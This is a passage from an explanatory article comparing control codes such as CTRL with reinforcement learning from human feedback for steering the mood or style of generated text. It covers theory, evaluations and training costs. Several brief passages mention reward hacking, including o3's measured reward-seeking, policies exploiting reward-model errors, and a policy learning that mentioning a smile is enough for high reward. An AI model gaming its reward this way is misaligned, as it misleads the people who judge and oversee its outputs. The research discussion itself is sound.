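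They do cite one observed departure from the ideal, which is that tuned models often get stuck on one way of earning reward when others would work as well. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 also looks more like the behavior of an agent than that of a model with a fixed condition. This evidence isn't decisive, since "text by an AI that wants to please its grader" is also a condition.

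If the goal is to get as close to conditioning as possible, the paper recommends asking people for the probability that a text has the attribute and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, which Hubinger and colleagues also treat as a form of conditioning, approximates conditioning well only if β is small. This reward makes successful texts only 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at β = 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

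### A learned reward is not a log-probability

A reward learned from comparisons can be off by a constant for each excerpt, but the constant cancels when Z normalizes the probabilities. The shape of the reward is a bigger problem.

A reward learned from comparisons behaves like log odds, which have no upper limit, whereas log-probabilities can't rise above 0. With log odds as the reward and β = 1, the target probabilities for the three continuations are about 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84, compared with 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47 under conditioning. The policy therefore moves much further toward the cheerful text than conditioning would.

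Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this has odd effects at the top of the scale. If two responses beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time, a reader would hardly notice the difference between them, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Yet the raw reward multiplies the better response's likelihood relative to the other by ten. Using the log of the probability of beating the reference as the reward reduces that factor to 1.01.

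Their remedy is to subtract the reward of a response that is just good enough and convert the result to a log-probability:

u(x) = ln σ( r(x) − r_ref )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. For helpfulness, they set r_ref so that about 85% of the starting model's responses to the same prompt fell below it. Above that level, further improvement earns very little. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at the same KL divergence and reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors. Other models did the judging, so it would be worth repeating the test with human raters.

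The same change makes it easier to ask for two attributes together. Suppose that one story has a 90% chance of counting as cheerful and a 90% chance of counting as formal, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their log odds have the same sum, so adding raw rewards gives the stories equal weight. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the chances, which gives the balanced story 1.8 times the weight of the other. This assumes that readers' judgments of the two attributes are independent for a given text.

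The scale of the reward also affects the target, since only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so β = 1 had no special meaning in their runs. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the target, one extra standard deviation of reward therefore multiplies a summary's probability relative to other summaries by about 22,000 for news and 300 trillion for Reddit. A policy that reached these targets would be close to one trained with no penalty.

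### How each method misses its target

Z is easy to compute by hand for three continuations, but there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. PPO therefore has to approach π\* by sampling, and the 2019 policies were still far from it when training ended.

The two methods also make different errors when they miss their targets. Next-token training minimizes KL(texts ‖ model), the divergence of the model from the labelled texts. If the model gave the grim continuation no probability, its loss would become infinite the first time that continuation appeared in the data. An imperfect code model therefore tends to spread its probability too widely and write some texts that don't belong. Reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(policy ‖ target). At β = 1, a policy that dropped the grim continuation and kept the other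 two in proportion would be only 0.14 nats from its target, so an imperfect policy tends to leave out some texts that belong.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can get worse as β shrinks. With a reward of 1 for valid text and 0 for invalid text, the ideal target for a tiny β keeps all the valid texts in their original proportions. A network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and a small β penalizes every invalid text heavily. Memorizing one valid text is an easy way to avoid the penalty, so training drifts toward a few valid outputs. The paper demonstrates this on a toy model and presents it as a qualitative prediction, but it fits the repeated smiles and wrinkled noses in the 2019 samples.

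### Learning from given texts or from its own

A control-code model learns from texts it didn't write, in the proportions in which they appear in the training data. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of texts that the policy has just written. This difference doesn't matter in theory, because both methods have the same target, but in practice training on the policy's own output catches the mistakes that the policy makes.

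The best evidence comes from methods that learn from preferences. These methods are *online* if the policy trains on its own fresh samples and *offline* if it trains on a fixed set of texts. (The 2019 runs with offline *rater* data were online by this definition, since the policy kept generating new continuations.) The best-known offline method, direct preference optimization, reverses the formula for π\* to get a reward from any policy, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. This reward is β · ln(π(x)/ρ(x)) plus a constant, so training can fit the policy directly to raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

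In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues compared the two using the same loss and the same comparisons. A model with 11 billion parameters supplied the preferences and judged the results. On all four data sets, including summaries and helpful dialogue, the online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance, even though they tuned the settings only for the offline runs.

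To find the cause, they tested whether the online policy had seen a wider range of texts. They saved everything it had trained on, shuffled it, and trained an offline policy on that. This barely helped on most of the data sets. Texts from a fully trained online policy didn't help much either, although they were much better than the original texts. It did help if at least one text in each pair came from the model that the offline policy started from. Apparently the comparisons have to involve texts that the policy is likely to write at that stage.

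None of these policies used control codes, so the result only partly applies to models that do. In the closest experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the loss with plain next-token training on the preferred text of each pair. Online training still did better on most of the data sets, but the shuffled texts now did about as well as fresh ones. For a control-code model, which is also trained by next-token prediction, this suggests that which texts the model sees matters more than when it sees them.

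Later studies mostly confirm the gap. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model won 85.5% of comparisons on a standard test after online training and 81.0% after offline training. However, online training had access to the judge throughout. The paper warns that online training may have no advantage when the only data are a fixed set of human comparisons, because it then depends on a newly trained reward model.

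This makes the 2024 result puzzling, since there the reward model learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy and could not add information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that recognizing good text is often easier than writing it. A reward model can learn to recognize good text from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under that simple model. Mood seems to be an example, since a reader can spot a cheerful ending much faster than they can write one.

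Training on its own samples also limits a policy. If the reference model almost never writes suspense, there will be almost no suspense to reward, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference methods can't overcome this by themselves. A code model can learn suspense from thrillers in its training data, even if a plain model would hardly ever produce such text. But it has no examples beyond the range of its labels. CTRL's ratings stop at 5.0, so no training text shows what should follow "Rating: 9.0", whereas a reward model can score any text, including text more cheerful than any it was trained on.

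## Testing the two side by side

Both methods fall short of their targets in practice, so we can't tell from the theory which one produces better stories. A fair test needs human judges, an independent classifier, and measures of fluency and variety, though each of these can mislead.

### Four measures and their weaknesses

People are the best judges of mood, but their judgments depend on the question they are asked. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the happiest of four continuations. Dathathri and colleagues showed people two passages and asked which better fit the requested mood, also allowing "both" or "neither". A continuation in which a constable smiles at Pearl might beat three neutral ones but lose to a passage that gushes about the best day of her life. A system's score in a paired test therefore depends on which system it is compared with. In the sentiment tests by Dathathri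 and colleagues, the same steering system scored from 61.1% to 84.4% depending on the comparison.

Classifiers often disagree. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 systems on the same prompts and scored the output with three topic classifiers, each 94% to 95% accurate on real news articles. On text from one of the systems, the classifiers detected the requested topic in 66%, 69% and 82% of cases, so high accuracy on human writing evidently doesn't carry over to generated text.

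Damaged text causes a different problem, because a classifier has to return some label even for nonsense. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that its classifier tends to fall back on a default label for such text, so a language model also judged each text for three attributes. In text from one failing method, the judge found an average of 0.80 of the three attributes, below the roughly 1.2 expected by chance, because much of the text expressed no attribute. The test classifier should also be separate from any classifier used for steering. *ECO Decoding* (2025) follows this rule, but its emotion classifier still mislabels about one in ten real lines of dialogue.

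Perplexity, the usual test of fluency, penalizes rare words. An alternative called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the words of a sentence S would have on their own:

SLOR(S) = ( ln p(S) − ln p_words(S) ) / length of S

Lorandi and Belz steered Llama 2 70B, a chat model, by prompting. In their sentiment tests, it ranked ninth of 13 entries on perplexity but fourth on SLOR. The two rankings were nearly the same when the two prompted chat models were excluded. Neither measure detects repetition. In the topic tests, CTRL ranked first on both, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with at least 59% for every other system.

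That last figure is a *Dist* score, the number of distinct words (Dist-1) or word sequences (Dist-2 and Dist-3) divided by the length of the text. The score depends on how much text the program counts at once. "The constable smiled at Pearl" has five distinct words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 1. Ten stories with only that sentence have a Dist-1 of 0.1 if the program pools them, but still 1 if it scores each story separately.

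Bad text can also look diverse. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), diversity metrics on average gave low-quality text higher scores than high-quality text, and metrics based on word sequences became much less accurate on the low-quality text. Dist scores count words, so ten descriptions of a smile count as diverse if their wording differs. The human judges in *ECO Decoding* therefore also rated how interesting a reply was, to catch systems that answer "That's great!" whenever the requested emotion is happiness.

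### How PPLM steers a frozen model

The first direct comparison of CTRL with a rater-tuned model came from a paper about a third method, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM). Dathathri and colleagues designed PPLM to steer a language model without training that model. A frozen GPT-2 with 345 million parameters generates the text, and a small attribute model estimates p(a|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. For sentiment, the attribute model is a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on movie reviews. Together, GPT-2 and the classifier define the same kind of target as a code model.

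While it writes, GPT-2 stores activations computed from the earlier text, here called H, and uses them to predict the next token. PPLM changes these activations before each new token:

1. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text is, say, very positive.
2. The program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to H raises ln p(a|x) fastest.
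3. It moves H a small step in that direction, H ← H + α · g/‖g‖. For sentiment, α is 0.03 and the program takes ten such steps per token.
4. GPT-2 predicts the next token again from the changed activations, and the program samples from the result.

For topics, a word list replaces the classifier. The score is the logarithm of the total probability GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. If a push raises that total from 2% to 8%, the score rises from −3.9 to −2.5. Related words not on the list also become more likely.

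Without safeguards, this procedure would find text that fools the classifier, as PPO did without a KL penalty. To prevent this, PPLM adds a KL term to each step, which keeps the new predictions close to the original ones. It also samples from a blend of the two distributions, which for sentiment is proportional to p_changed^0.95 · p_original^0.05. These safeguards can fail when α is too high. With science as the topic and "The potato" as the opening, raising α made the text more scientific until, at 0.05, it repeated the word "experiment" over and over.

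PPLM then generates ten passages, discards repetitive ones and keeps the passage with the highest attribute score. The table shows how often people found the requested sentiment with and without this selection.

| | One passage | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-2 with changed activations | 39.6% | 73.7% |

Selecting from ten passages of plain GPT-2 worked about as well as changing the activations. It took both to reach 73.7%.

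### The 2019 results

The sentiment test used 15 short openings, including "The chicken", "The lake" and "Once upon a time". CTRL received the control code for reviews with a rating of 5.0 (positive) or 1.0 (negative). It generated one text per opening and sentiment, because its near-greedy sampling gives only one. The rater-tuned GPT-2 can generate only positive text, and it produced three texts per opening. Three people compared each baseline text with one from PPLM, and the majority decided. A separate classifier, trained on IMDB movie reviews, also scored the texts.

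| | Requested sentiment, by people | By classifier | Perplexity | Dist-3 | Fluency, by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| Rater-tuned GPT-2, positive only | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 0.94 | 3.31 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 70.0% against CTRL, 84.4% against the rater-tuned model | 78.8% | 46.6 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 0.86 | 3.54 |

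(PPLM's figures for the classifier, perplexity, Dist-3 and fluency come from its own main test, as do all of plain GPT-2's.)

In paired tests, 50.0% of CTRL's texts and 56.0% of PPLM's counted as on topic, and the two were almost equally fluent. The comparison covers only five of PPLM's seven topics, because CTRL has no matching codes for military and space. CTRL's results varied widely by code. All of its texts with the code Christianity counted as religious, but only a quarter of those with the code Legal counted as legal.

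Taken at face value, the sentiment table suggests that control codes work and that training on human comparisons hardly does. The second conclusion conflicts with OpenAI's own test, in which raters preferred the tuned model on 88% of excerpts.

### Why the comparison settles little

The samples are small. CTRL's 76.7% is 23 texts out of 30, and PPLM's 70.0% is 21 out of 30. With sampling error alone, CTRL's true rate could be between about 59% and 88%, so the two are effectively tied. The topic results, 50 texts against 56 out of 100, are also too close to show which is better.

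Each PPLM text was also selected from ten attempts, while the other systems' texts were not selected this way. With only one attempt per text, PPLM scored 39.6% in its main test. This suggests that CTRL would have easily beaten it on equal terms, but that is an inference, because the main test compared PPLM with different systems.

The 13.3% for the rater-tuned model may be a mistake. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives 26.7%, exactly twice as much. Every other system's score in the main table is the average of its positive and negative results, but the rater-tuned model was tested only on the positive half. Someone probably averaged its 26.7% with a zero for the missing negative half. If so, the correct figure is 26.7%, or 12 of 45 texts, which is still low but higher than the 3.7% plain GPT-2 scored on the positive half of its own test.

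It's also unclear which model Dathathri and colleagues tested. Their overview of methods lists the rater-tuned model at 345 million parameters, while the appendix describes it only as a recently released model and links to OpenAI's code. But Ziegler and colleagues used 774 million parameters in their human-rater experiments, and the only tuned models they released had 124 million. Dathathri and colleagues therefore most likely tested a 124-million-parameter model, about a sixth the size of the one that won 88% of excerpts. It may also have been trained on comparisons of the larger model's text, since those are the labels OpenAI released.

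The reinforcement learning model faced an unfamiliar task. It had trained on fiction excerpts that ended at a full stop, and the reward covered only the next 24 tokens. A test opening such as "The chicken" is two words long and stops mid-sentence. If the test passages ran to several sentences, as PPLM's printed samples do, much of their text also fell beyond the length that the reward covered. The same openings suited CTRL well, because its star ratings prompt it to write reviews and many of the openings name things people review, such as books, movies, paintings and pizzas.

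The judges' question also differed from the training question. OpenAI's raters had judged the mood of a story, while the PPLM test compared each text with a passage that PPLM had chosen from ten because a movie-review classifier scored it highest. A quietly cheerful text could easily lose to such an enthusiastic passage. This would explain why the classifier labelled 77.8% of the tuned model's texts positive while people rarely chose them. However, the classifier may have labelled odd text positive by default, which would explain the gap equally well, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. CTRL's 96.6% may also be somewhat inflated, since a classifier trained on reviews scored text from a model that writes reviews.

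People rated the tuned model's fluency only slightly below CTRL's, despite its high average perplexity of 217. The standard deviation was 176, so a few very strange texts could account for much of that average. The tuned model's Dist scores were the highest in the table, but poor text tends to score well on them.

### Later tests on shared prompts

Larger experiments have since tested CTRL on the same prompts as other systems. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) took openings from web pages and sorted them by the mood of plain GPT-2's continuations. GPT-2 continues neutral prompts with positive and negative text equally often, but almost always matches the mood of positive and negative prompts. Each system wrote 25 continuations per prompt. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reused these prompts and results and added GPT-2 trained with PPO and a KL penalty. The table gives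 the share of continuations that a classifier labeled with the requested mood.

| Task | Plain GPT-2 | PPLM | CTRL | GPT-2 with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text from neutral prompts | 50% | 53% | 62% | 94% |
| Positive text from negative prompts | 0% | 9% | 19% | 43% |
| Negative text from neutral prompts | 50% | 61% | 62% | 96% |
| Negative text from positive prompts | 1% | 10% | 21% | 68% |

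Reinforcement learning now does far better than control codes, reversing the earlier ranking. CTRL also scores much lower on neutral prompts than the 96.6% measured with a classifier in 2019. A review code probably has less effect after natural web text than after "The pizza". The drop on prompts with the opposite mood fits the prediction that a code has less effect once the earlier text has set the tone.

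But PPO had a large advantage in this test. Its reward came from the same sentiment classifier that scored the test, with no human raters, and it trained on 85,000 prompts from the same collection. CTRL's training used neither the classifier nor those prompts. The two systems also started from different language models. Human judges compared each system with the method that Lu and colleagues were proposing. On positive text, that method beat CTRL by 46% to 12% but PPO by only 16% to 6%, with the remaining pairs undecided. PPO's lead over CTRL therefore doesn't seem to come entirely from the choice of classifier.

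The perplexities in that paper are harder to use. PPO is listed at 15 and CTRL at 44, but the CTRL figure comes unchanged from Liu and colleagues, who list plain GPT-2 at 29. Lu and colleagues list the same model at 11, so the two groups seem to have calculated perplexity differently.

Lorandi and Belz tried to remove such differences by running every system themselves, with three random seeds and four sets of prompts. Most systems did worse than their original papers had reported. On topic control, CTRL scored 40.6% and PPLM 72.1%, but these scores aren't directly comparable because CTRL had codes for three of the four topics, while PPLM had word lists for only science and technology. That was the easiest topic for every system, so PPLM's average apparently leaves out the harder ones.

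CTRL's very low diversity in that study is also misleading. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its Dist-3 was 0.86, slightly above plain GPT-2's. Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings, and CTRL's are nearly greedy, so the sampling method is a likelier cause than the codes. (The two studies also pooled their texts differently.)

None of these experiments compares codes with a reward learned from human raters while keeping the rest the same.

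### A test that would separate the methods

The procedures already described make such a test possible. Both methods should start from the same open model, fine-tuned on the same collection of stories, and target the same attribute, such as a happy mood. Raters compare four continuations for each of 5,000 excerpts, and researchers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. They then use PPO to train a policy on this reward model. For the control-code model, they sample two million continuations from the starting model, as many as PPO generates, and use the same reward model to label each one "Mood: happy" or "Mood: other". They then train the starting model on the labeled text with next-token prediction.

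Both models would then learn from the same human judgments and the same labelling errors, so any difference between them would have to come from the training method. CTRL differs from this setup because its labels came with its text. Another control-code model, trained on labels from the stories' source, would show how much is lost by using such labels instead of ones based on human judgments.

The test prompts should include book excerpts like those in training, short openings like "The lake", and grim scenes that are hard to continue happily. Both models should have the same temperature, length limit and number of attempts, so if the best of ten outputs is used for one model, the same should be done for the other.

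β and γ each change the strength of the effect, so comparing the models at a single strength would be arbitrary. It's better to test several strengths and plot the share of happy texts against KL divergence from the starting model. This is possible here because both models have the same starting model. A second plot can show the share of happy texts against diversity, as *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) does with sentiment and distinct three-word sequences. One method is clearly better if it produces more happy texts at every level of divergence and diversity.

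The judges should be people who had no part in training the reward model. They would compare each continuation with one from the starting model, so that both methods have the same baseline, and answer separate questions about mood, fluency and fit with the excerpt. Three classifiers not used in training can score a larger sample, with their disagreements reported alongside the average. For diversity, the judges could also read ten continuations of the same excerpt and count how many different things happen, since Dist scores can miss repetition when the same event is described in different words.

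The sample has to be much larger than in 2019. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 76.7% versus 70.0% at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly 700 texts per method. Each method also needs several training runs, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

Earlier findings suggest that the code model would probably do worst on the grim excerpts, where the prompt's tone conflicts with the code. The policy would probably do better on those excerpts but describe fewer different events, if it again learns that mentioning a smile is enough to earn a high reward.

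## What each method costs to train and to run

A fair test needs several training runs per method, which is practical only if a single run is cheap. Neither 2019 paper states its training cost, but both give enough detail to estimate it.

### Training CTRL from scratch

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3, a processor built for neural networks. Two weeks on 256 cores comes to about 86,000 core-hours. In that time the model went through 800,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. If every sequence had 256 tokens, it processed

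800,000 × 1,024 × 256 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for turning tokens into arithmetic operations, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it. To predict a token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so training needs six operations per parameter per token:

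6 × (1.63 × 10⁹ parameters) × (2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations.

This estimate could be too low by a factor of two, because Keskar and colleagues also trained with 512-token sequences. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. CTRL has about 320 million of these, and omitting them would lower the estimate to 1.7 × 10²¹. But CTRL also uses them to score every possible next token, so it makes sense to count them.

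For a price, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts a TPU v3 at $8 an hour in 2019. Karpathy writes of "chips", but the figure matches Google's list price for a board of eight cores. At $1 per core-hour, CTRL's training cost about $86,000. (If the price was for a single chip with two cores, the bill was four times higher.)

### Tuning GPT-2 for one style

In the sentiment run, the average excerpt has 48 tokens and the policy writes 24 more, for a total of about 72 per continuation. Two million continuations make 1.44 × 10⁸ tokens, but each token goes through a network several times.

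| Stage | Operations per parameter per token | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reads the excerpt and writes | 2 | 0.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| The reference model and reward model score the text | 4 | 0.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| PPO makes four training passes | 24 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total for 774 million parameters | 30 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |

This is about 600 times less compute than CTRL's training took. According to Hugging Face, the released code pads every text to 88 tokens, which would raise the total to 4.1 × 10¹⁸ and lower the ratio to 500. Fitting the reward model adds about 0.2%, since 5,000 comparisons contain little text. Training for a second style doubles the compute, whereas CTRL's training covers all 50 domain codes.

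If PPO used the hardware as efficiently as CTRL's training did, training one style would take 140 core-hours, or $140. The raters probably cost more. Ziegler and colleagues don't report what they paid, but a rater has to read roughly 100 words per comparison. If that takes 40 seconds and raters earn $20 an hour, 5,000 comparisons take 56 hours and cost $1,100. Screening the raters could double that. Each test comparing two models needed 3,072 more judgments, three for each of 1,024 excerpts, which adds almost $700 at the same rates.

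### What the factor of 600 leaves out

CTRL's total includes pretraining, while the sentiment run started from a pretrained model. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent $43,000 on pretraining GPT-2, using 32 TPUs for a week. That seems to be for the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the 774-million-parameter version may have cost about half as much. When the tuned model's total also includes pretraining, CTRL costs two to four times as much.

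The estimate also leaves out the fine-tuning on books. BookCorpus has about a billion words, so a single pass would take around 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly twice as many as the reinforcement learning that followed.

For someone who is going to pretrain a model anyway, the relevant figure is how much computation the codes add. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* calls the overhead negligible. In CTRL, the domain code takes up one token in 256, or 0.4% of the training computation, but that is still 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice as many as the entire sentiment run.

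For someone who already has a pretrained model, the two methods differ much less in training compute. Suppose both use the same two million continuations and the same reward model. Training with codes takes 2 operations per parameter per token to write the text, 2 to score it and 6 for one pass of next-token training, for a total of 10. PPO takes 30, and most of the difference comes from its four training passes. With one pass, it would take 12.

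Pretraining has also become far cheaper. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests by training a model for three hours on eight H100 GPUs. This costs about $73, which is 600 times less than in 2019. A hobbyist could therefore afford to train a small model with its own control codes, although those tests don't measure how well a model follows codes.

### Costs that the totals hide

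Counting operations makes reinforcement learning look cheaper than it is. In the sentiment estimate, writing the continuations accounts for 7% of the operations. But when the developers of *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training framework, timed PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, generating text took 80% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 60–70%. Next-token training can process all the tokens of a text at once, but a policy has to write them one after another, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. (The 2019 policies wrote only 24 tokens at a time and trained on them four times, so generation probably took a smaller share of their time.)

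The GPUs also sit idle while they wait for each other. Hugging Face's attempt at the summarization task used only about 30% of its GPUs' capacity and took almost four days. At $31.21 an hour for the machine, the run cost about $3,000, and it didn't reproduce the original result.

Reinforcement learning also needs more memory than next-token training. Ziegler and colleagues used three networks during training: the reward model, the reference model, and the policy, which also contained the value function. Many later systems make the value function a fourth network. Training a network with the Adam optimizer usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, and running one takes 2. For models with 8 billion parameters, next-token training needs about 128 GB, while PPO with four networks needs about 288 GB because it trains two of them and runs the other two. Neither figure includes working memory.

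Nobody has published the engineering hours, but the code released in 2019 gives some idea of the effort involved. Hugging Face found that it ran only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which only one cloud provider offered. The 16 GB V100 ran out of memory, and the newer A100 couldn't run the old software. Supervised methods need tuning too. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports 27 trials to find good settings for fine-tuning on selected samples, while the reinforcement learning used a published recipe almost unchanged.

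Poor labels can waste more money than inefficient code. Comparing four summaries means reading up to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes. At that pace, the 60,000 comparisons for one summarization task took up to 2,500 hours of raters' time, worth $50,000 at $20 an hour. The model trained on those comparisons learned to copy sentences. CTRL's mostly free labels avoid this expense only if they match the attribute the user wants.

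### Serving many attributes

A server for CTRL holds one set of weights and can process requests with different codes in the same batch. Tuning a separate model for each style requires a set of weights for each one. At four bytes per parameter, CTRL takes up 6.5 GB and a 774-million-parameter model takes up 3.1 GB, so ten styles would need 31 GB. Disk space is cheap, but a model has to be in GPU memory to answer quickly. A model for a rarely requested style either occupies that memory while idle or makes users wait while it loads.

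With models of equal size, both methods use about the same compute to generate each token. A tuned policy doesn't need its reward model or reference model after training, and a control code adds only a few tokens to the prompt. Fan and colleagues' γ setting is an exception, roughly doubling the compute because it requires two predictions for every token.

A tuned model no longer has to be a complete copy of the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Chaudhry used it on a model with 4 billion parameters, where each adapter would be about 3% of the model's size. One base model with ten adapters could then produce ten styles.

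Reinforcement learning can also produce a single model for many attributes. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use PPO to train a model whose prompt states how much weight each goal should get, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They compare this single model with the several that other methods have to keep. Training separately for each mix of goals takes one model per mix. Training one expert per goal takes fewer, but some of these methods run every expert for each new token. CTRL's advantage in serving therefore comes from taking the attribute as input, which a model trained with PPO can also do.

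### 65 hours against 730

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known direct measurement of training cost. The study, done at NVIDIA, compared PPO with three simpler methods of steering a model toward helpfulness. All four methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to follow instructions.

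The researchers trained a reward model on public sets of human comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 existing answers. The first method trained only on answers with above-average scores. The second trained on all the answers but gave high-scoring ones more weight in the loss. The third, *conditional alignment*, put each answer's reward score in front of it as a numeric control code and trained on all the answers by next-token prediction. To get a good answer, the user asks for a score of 5.0, although most of the training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5. PPO used the prompts from the same 100,000 samples, but the model generated new answers to them.

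| Method | A100 GPU-hours | Average score from GPT-4 (1–10) | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.45 | 4 |
| Filtering | 27.5 | 6.05 | 3 |
| Weighting | 64 | 5.62 | 5 |
| Reward-scored codes | 65 | 7.06 | tied for 1 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.02 | tied for 1 |

Fine-tuning on reward-scored codes took 9% as long as PPO. The quality scores come from answers to 160 prompts. GPT-4 scored the code model higher on one of the two sets of prompts (7.65 to 7.42) and PPO higher on the other (6.62 to 6.47), so neither method clearly won. Human raters ranked answers by richness, clarity and friendliness but did not check whether they were true. That matters because one answer from the code model cited a report for the claim that people send 200 million text messages a minute, and GPT-4 praised the answer for its detail.

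The time difference is less convincing as a general result because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, they had not optimized their PPO system. They used only one technique to speed up generation and did not let generation overlap with other work. They also spread the four networks over 12 machines, more than an 8-billion-parameter model requires, to find the problems that a 70-billion-parameter model would cause.

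With four separate networks and one training pass, PPO needs roughly 20 operations per parameter per token: 2 to generate the text, 6 to score it with the other three networks, and 12 to train the policy and value function. Scoring existing text and training on it once takes 8. PPO took 11 times as long, but if the texts were equally long, it required only about 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Slow generation and idle hardware probably account for most of the remaining difference.

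### How the gap has changed

Engineers have since reduced the idle time. *OPPO* (2025) starts scoring an answer while the policy is still generating it, and postpones unusually long answers to a later step so that they don't delay the rest. This made PPO training up to 2.8 times faster. The same speedup would have cut Hu and colleagues' 730 hours to about 260, still four times as long as the codes took, though their system may not have gained as much.

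Newer algorithms also need fewer networks. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the value function by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. Chaudhry's experiments used a program to check the answers and had no KL penalty, so training needed neither a reward model nor a reference model. An attribute like mood still requires both, although with LoRA the base model can serve as the reference when the adapter is switched off.

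Training methods that don't generate text now also take little compute. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization of an 8-billion-parameter model took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours.

Some of the compute savings that researchers credit to supervised training may come from training one model instead of several. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put reward values in the prompt and fine-tuned on the result, which took about 10% of the GPU-hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. But Lee and colleagues' single model, trained with PPO, also took about a tenth as long as training a separate model for each mix of goals. It used 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any method they compared it with.

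A lower training cost is a saving only if the resulting model is just as good. Chaudhry gave GRPO and supervised fine-tuning the same prompts and 19,200 sampled answers each. The task was to count or add up numbers that met certain conditions, and the supervised method trained only on correct answers. GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on mixed ones. On the easy prompts, GRPO also trained on less text, using 12.4 million tokens compared with 47.2 million for the supervised method, which went over its correct answers several times. In a similar comparison, three rounds of fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap.

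This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' result for codes, because codes keep failures and label them. Chaudhry's supervised method discards failures, as did Hu and colleagues' filtering, which also fell well short of PPO. None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between reward-scored codes and PPO on a well-optimized system, so the elevenfold difference from 2023 has not been directly updated.

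Karpathy's figures imply a price of about $3 per H100-hour. Even at that rate, 730 hours on the older A100s would cost about $2,200, which is also the estimated cost of collecting 5,000 comparisons and screening the raters. For models of this size, a team that has to collect its own comparisons may save as much money by needing fewer of them as by avoiding PPO.

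## Adding an attribute after training

The cost estimates so far assume that a team knows in advance which attributes it wants, but requests often come later. Suppose a publisher has a copy of CTRL and a GPT-2 tuned for cheerful stories. An editor now wants Pearl's visit to the police station in formal prose, but neither model has a setting for formality.

### Finding a code that comes close

With CTRL, the easiest solution is to use an existing code that already produces similar text. The Wikipedia code produces formal prose, but in the form of encyclopedia articles. Books is more promising, because Project Gutenberg's e-books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright and their prose tends to be more formal than a modern novel's. The Links code also accepts invented addresses, so the editor could try one on a court or ministry website.

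To help choose a code, the editor can use CTRL to rank its codes by how well they fit a page in the right style, then try the ones at the top. The ranking depends on subject as well as style, so the page should be about something like a police station, not tax law. Sometimes no code is suitable, as with military and space topics in the PPLM test.

### Teaching CTRL new codes

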